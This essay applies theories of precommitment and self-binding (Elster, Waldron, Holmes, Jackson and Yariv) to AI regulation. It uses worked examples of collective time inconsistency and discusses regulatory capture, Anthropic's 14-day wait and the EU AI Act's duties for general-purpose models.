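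A commitment can be hard to undo and still have been made on impulse. Cowen cites a study of American radio appeals during the Second World War, which found that some listeners telephoned at once to pledge money because they wanted to commit themselves before they had second thoughts. Similarly, a legislature could pass a permanent ban in the week after an AI disaster, or a company could sign ten-year contracts for chips at the height of a boom.

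Robert Sugden, an economist who criticizes behavioural paternalism, doubts that people have a true preference that a rule could serve. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden consider a diner who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. Even a diner with perfect logic and willpower might find the nearest food more appealing, in which case neither choice would be a mistake for a paternalist to identify and correct. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people, including people who change their minds.

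In the example, the user with present bias values a release at −2.4 one period before it happens and at 1.6 on the day. Many economists resolve this conflict by setting β to 1, which makes the release worth −4, but in doing so they have already sided with the patient self.

Those who trust considered judgement can reply that the two selves' preferences should not carry equal weight. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people act freely when they can form desires about their own desires. When a smoker wishes he did not want cigarettes, only the wish is a judgement about the other desire. Considered judgement also deserves more weight when it draws on experience. Someone who has used a flattering chatbot for a year and then asks for a limit knows what both options are like.

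People may also approve of a restraint afterwards. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who pointed out that Ulysses thanked his crew for refusing to untie him.

Being calm when making a rule is not enough to justify enforcing it later, though. Partisan Review (1984) discusses Schelling's observation that he could not make a binding agreement to be put to death once his mind or body had deteriorated to a certain point. Few people would want a doctor to carry out such an agreement while the patient pleaded to live, even if the patient had been calm when he signed it. The earlier self has a better claim if the later self is likely to be mistaken and will probably be glad of the restraint.

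Cowen also concedes that self-discipline may benefit society even when it makes the disciplined person worse off, because hard work and saving help other people. This suggests a different defence of AI restrictions. If a model endangers people who don't use it, a legislature can restrict it without deciding which of a user's selves is right.

### A society is not one person

Elster once thought that self-binding could be extended, with some caution, from individuals to constitutions. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) says he changed his mind because the historian Jens Arup Seip told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster considers this too stark but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. In an article that appeared in Spanish, he also warns that treating a group as one large individual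 can be very misleading.

The American constitution, for example, prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. The nation had nominally bound itself, but the people who suffered from this restraint had no part in making it.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that talk of precommitment disguises disagreement. Kis (2009) explains his reasoning in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. Ulysses was lucid when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and enchanted when he ordered them to release him, so they could tell which order to follow. Suppose instead that 60% of a country's voters support a constitutional rule and, ten years later, 55% oppose it. Everyone may have been rational both times. More people now hold a view that some held all along, and there is no reason to treat the earlier majority as the country's real voice.

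The crew also had exact instructions, while judges have to interpret broad principles. Waldron (2006) adds that the people drafting a bill of rights may choose its wording to get round their disagreements. The same could happen with AI laws, since legislators who disagree about which systems are dangerous could all vote to ban "superintelligence" and leave a regulator or a court to decide what they had banned.

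This matters to Waldron because he regards taking part in law-making as a basic right, which he calls "the right of rights" in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*. He accepts that majorities can panic, but thinks a delaying procedure would deal with this without taking the final decision away from them. For instance, a legislature could require two votes, six months apart, to repeal a safety rule. His objection therefore has little force against an ordinary AI law, which the next majority can repeal, but much more against a constitutional amendment or a lock on AI chips that nobody can lift without other countries' consent.

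Stephen Holmes defends constitutional limits in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), which opens with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. As Kis explains it, Holmes's answer is that individuals cannot decide anything together until they have a procedure for deciding. If anyone who loses a vote can reopen the question of how to vote, the group will never settle anything, so fixed rules can give later generations a power they would otherwise lack. Similarly, a law that set in advance who tests AI models and who can block them might let a government act on a dangerous model within days, rather than argue over whose job it was.

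Waldron replies that choosing a procedure differs from ruling out a decision. A parliament's voting rules let it ban or permit a model, but an entrenched ban stops it from permitting the model. Kis accepts the distinction but points out that some procedures are more likely than others to produce good decisions. People who choose a better procedure are deliberately excluding some of the bad decisions that a worse one would allow, and they have reason to do this even if they expect to stay perfectly rational. Kis adds that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports, because members of parliament are also a tiny part of the population and use their own judgement.

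Other scholars defend some form of precommitment. Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, argues that Waldron underestimates how complex the institutions of self-government are. The philosopher Wil Waluchow finds considerable truth in the comparison with Ulysses, even though people disagree deeply about what their rights imply. *Ulysses Rebound*, a 2025 thesis from York University in Canada, argues that a commitment can be real without being self-imposed. If that is right, binding other people does not by itself disqualify a rule, but the rule-makers still need to explain why those people should accept it.

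One possible explanation is that the public endorsed the rule after proper debate. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, describes how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used a 1986 poll in which 71% of British people thought a bill of rights would improve their democracy. Dworkin did not consider the poll sufficient. He wanted an intense period of public debate, and thought support that survived it would prove something. By this standard, the 64% of Americans who think AI is developing too fast have not yet endorsed a waiting period, though their view is a reason to start debating one.

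Waldron also objects that a popular vote does not make a rule democratic. If people voted for a dictatorship, they would still get a dictatorship. González-Ricoy agrees about political rights, such as the right to vote, but argues that other rights, including privacy, do gain democratic standing from the way people adopt them. A waiting period for AI models would probably belong with privacy, since it leaves everyone's vote intact. A law that gave three companies permanent control over everybody's access to AI would be harder to defend, even after a referendum, because it could change who governs.

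### A group may have no stable preference

A group can reverse its decision even if none of its members change their minds. Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove this in *Collective Dynamic Choice* for groups whose members discount the future at different rates. Such differences are common. For example, a 75-year-old hoping for a cure has a reason to be impatient that a 20-year-old lacks.

Suppose two people have equal weight in a decision. One has a yearly discount factor of 0.5, so a benefit a year away is worth half as much to her as one today. The other has a factor of 0.9. They can have an AI model that brings each a benefit of 73, or wait a year longer for a better one that brings each 100.

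| Option | Value to the impatient member (0.5) | Value to the patient member (0.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 now | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| 100 in one year | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| 73 in one year | 36.5 | 65.7 | 51.1 |
| 100 in two years | 25 | 81 | 53 |

If the earlier model is available today, the group prefers it, with an average discounted value of 73 against 70 for the better model. If both dates are a year further off, the group prefers to wait for the better model, by 53 to 51.1. Yet neither member has changed their mind. The impatient member prefers the earlier model in both cases, and the patient member prefers the better one. The group's choice changes because the impatient member discounts distant benefits more heavily, so her preference counts for less in the average when both models are further off.

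This looks exactly like present bias, although neither member has any. An observer who saw a country plan for caution and then choose speed might wrongly conclude that its citizens lacked self-control. Researchers therefore have to follow individuals over time to detect present bias, because averages can mislead them. A rule that forced this group to wait would give the patient member what she wanted and override the impatient member's preference, rather than protect the group from temptation.

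Jackson and Yariv (2015) show that this problem extends beyond averaging. If members discount the future at different rates, any method of combining their preferences will be inconsistent over time unless it ignores unanimous agreement or makes one member a dictator.

A simple vote between the two models would not reverse, because neither member would change their vote. But votes on more than two options can cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This could happen, for example, when three legislators with discount factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 choose between three release plans.

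| Plan | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.7 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now (195 at once) | 195 | 195 | 195 |
| Full release in a year (280 then) | 140 | 196 | 252 |
| Limited release now, full release in two years (96 at once, 200 later) | 146 | 194 | 258 |

Release in a year defeats release now, release now defeats the limited release, and the limited release defeats release in a year, each by two votes to one. If the legislators vote between two plans and then between the winner and the third, the third plan always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the outcome, and can present it as the will of the majority.

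In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, participants made choices on behalf of other people with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the participants showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can be consistent if it lets its members' weights change over time. Jackson and Yariv assume that the weights stay fixed. Under Millner and Heal's condition, each member's weight changes in proportion to their discount factor. In the two-person example, the impatient member's weight would fall from 50% to about 36% after a year. The group would then value the better model at 75.7 and the earlier one at 73, so it would keep to its plan to wait. Millner and Heal also point out that the laboratory participants made one-off choices and never had to decide whether to carry out an earlier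 plan.

To show why a group might accept changing weights, they imagine twins who split an inheritance equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her half while Bertha has saved hers. A planner who still gave them equal weight would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, who had already enjoyed more of the money. Most people would find this unfair, which is a reason to honour the original division.

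With this remedy, however, the impatient member in the two-person example would have only about 0.3% of the weight after ten years. The group would keep its commitment, but the patient member would be close to a dictator. The twins' case also assumes that the same people are present throughout, whereas a long-lasting AI rule will eventually govern people who had no part in the original decision.

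### People who cannot consent

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. He used mortality tables to estimate that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that this would create constant uncertainty about property and government, and that one generation can fairly pass on a debt if the debt paid for something that benefits later generations, such as independence.

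On Jefferson's view, each generation would have to renew a permanent ban on superintelligence. But his principle also counts against reckless deployment. He said that the living hold the earth "in usufruct", a legal term for the right to use something without ruining it. Deploying an irreversible technology binds later generations more tightly than banning it does, because they can repeal a ban but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and they will not exist at all if AI causes human extinction.

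Some governments have appointed officials to speak for future generations. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner who advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider the long term, but cannot veto their decisions. Hungary appointed a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then folded the post into a general ombudsman's office a few years later. Such offices are easy to weaken because the people they represent cannot vote. The officials also have to guess what future people will want, and could mistake their own preferences for those of future people.

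Millner and Heal illustrate the gap between the ideal and ordinary politics with the example of a country that discovers a large oil deposit. A planner who counted everyone equally would add up the lifetime wellbeing of all citizens, including those not yet born, regardless of how generous the current generation felt. In practice, living citizens decide how much oil to extract, and future people benefit only to the extent that those citizens care about them.

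Delay can also harm future people. Suppose AI would make incomes grow by 3% a year. After 50 years they would be 4.38 times as high as at the start, but only 4.26 times as high if growth began a year late. The delay would leave everyone about 3% poorer, though still far richer than people today. The loss would be much more serious for a child born with a disease that earlier deployment would have cured.

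Whether delay is worth it for future people depends mostly on the danger it averts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that delaying humanity's expansion into space would forgo an enormous number of possible lives. Even so, he concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Many people reject the premise that a possible person who never exists has lost something. An advocate for those who will exist could still accept a long pause that clearly reduced the risk of catastrophe, and object to one that mainly delayed medicine.

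### When the rule's authors gain from it

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He noted that the American board that licensed airlines had not approved any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Safety rules for AI could protect established developers in the same way.

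David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture at the expense of start-ups. Amodei replied that the company had supported California's SB 53, whose main requirements apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Such an exemption protects start-ups but still leaves incumbents with some advantage. If complying with a stricter law cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company just above the threshold, but about 0.03% for one with revenue of $65 billion.

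Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that hold back its competitors, whereas Charlie Bullock of LawAI suspects it wants to avoid rules that would hold back Anthropic itself. According to Common Dreams, the industry draft that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted in October 2026 would have overridden some state laws and, in most cases, prevented the government from blocking a dangerous model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. A company could have both motives, so a developer's support for "regulation" is hard to interpret without knowing what the bill contains.

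In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that people are often too quick to allege capture. They think an accuser should show what the public interest required, that the policy moved away from it, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. Showing that a company gained is not enough, since airlines also gain from safety rules that make passengers willing to fly. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but his essay gives no figure for the loss. Bullock proposes a better test, in which supporters of regulation write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and then ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

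Capture is also easier when regulators know little. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a new model might become, so approving models case by case will fail. A regulator who can't judge the danger would depend heavily on the developer's evidence. A fixed waiting period is less vulnerable to capture because it starts automatically, but developers would probably lobby hard against any extension.

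Officials have short-run aims of their own, which can lead them to favour releasing AI too early or too late. A president who wants good economic news before an election may press for early release. An agency head may be too cautious, because a disaster would end their career, while patients who missed out on a treatment would probably never know whom to blame. Making an agency independent protects it from the president but also leaves its staff freer to pursue their own aims. A legislature can limit this by requiring the agency to publish what people are likely to lose from each delay, as well as the danger it should prevent. It can also bar officials from joining the companies they regulated until several years after they leave office.

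### Four tests of a claim to speak for the long run

People who claim that a rule serves others' long-run preference should be able to say whether those it binds endorsed it beforehand. Ulysses himself ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, but a public can endorse a rule only through a vote or a long debate, and some people will still dissent. They should also be able to say whether those who wrote the rule sacrifice anything under it. Seip's remark is a reason for suspicion when only other people do.

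Another test is whether people can revise the rule, since its drafters may be wrong and later generations may disagree with them. But a binding rule also has to be hard to drop while the temptation lasts. It can meet both needs if the process for revising it is slow, or if it expires unless someone renews it.

Finally, people should endorse the rule when asked after the temptation or danger has passed. While Ulysses could hear the Sirens' song, he would have condemned his own order to keep him tied to the mast. Even later approval is imperfect evidence, because people may not miss a product they never had.

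Anthropic's 14-day wait and the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models give different results.

| Test | Anthropic's 14-day wait | EU duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed beforehand by those it binds | Yes, by the managers who set it | By elected representatives in Europe, but not by most of the developers |
| Authors bear the cost | Largely | Partly |
| Open to revision | Yes, by the company alone | Yes, through the EU's legislative process |
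| Endorsed afterwards | Too early to tell | Kept by the EU in 2026, but users' views are unclear |

Anthropic's wait raises few concerns about consent or burdens on others because the company restricts itself and slows its own research. Its newer shareholders did not choose the rule, but anyone who bought shares after the company announced it could take it into account. The rule is so easy to revise that it hardly binds managers who change their minds, and the company cannot claim that the public has endorsed it. If the wait prevents a disaster, most of the people it protects will be outsiders whom nobody consulted, though they give up very little. Anthropic could learn more by asking its researchers, after several waits, whether the extra time had changed any decision.

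The EU's duties have a stronger claim to public consent. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the member states' governments approved it that May. Waldron would still object to calling this a decision by Europe as a whole, since some voters opposed it and most never considered these particular duties. But he would presumably think an elected parliament is the right place to settle the disagreement.

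The rule does less well on the test of cost, because most frontier developers are American. Europeans may have to wait longer for some models, and the duties also apply to the French developer Mistral, but legislators in a region with few such companies can restrict them with relatively little harm to their own industry. American developers can object that they had no vote, although they chose to sell in Europe and had ample opportunity to lobby.

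The EU can revise the duties, and it showed in 2026 that it could amend other parts of the Act within a year. It left these duties in place when companies asked for a pause, which is some evidence that its institutions still support them. This is weaker evidence of public support, because the Commission has not yet used the Act to withdraw a popular model. Europeans could better judge the law after losing access to a model they relied on and learning why.
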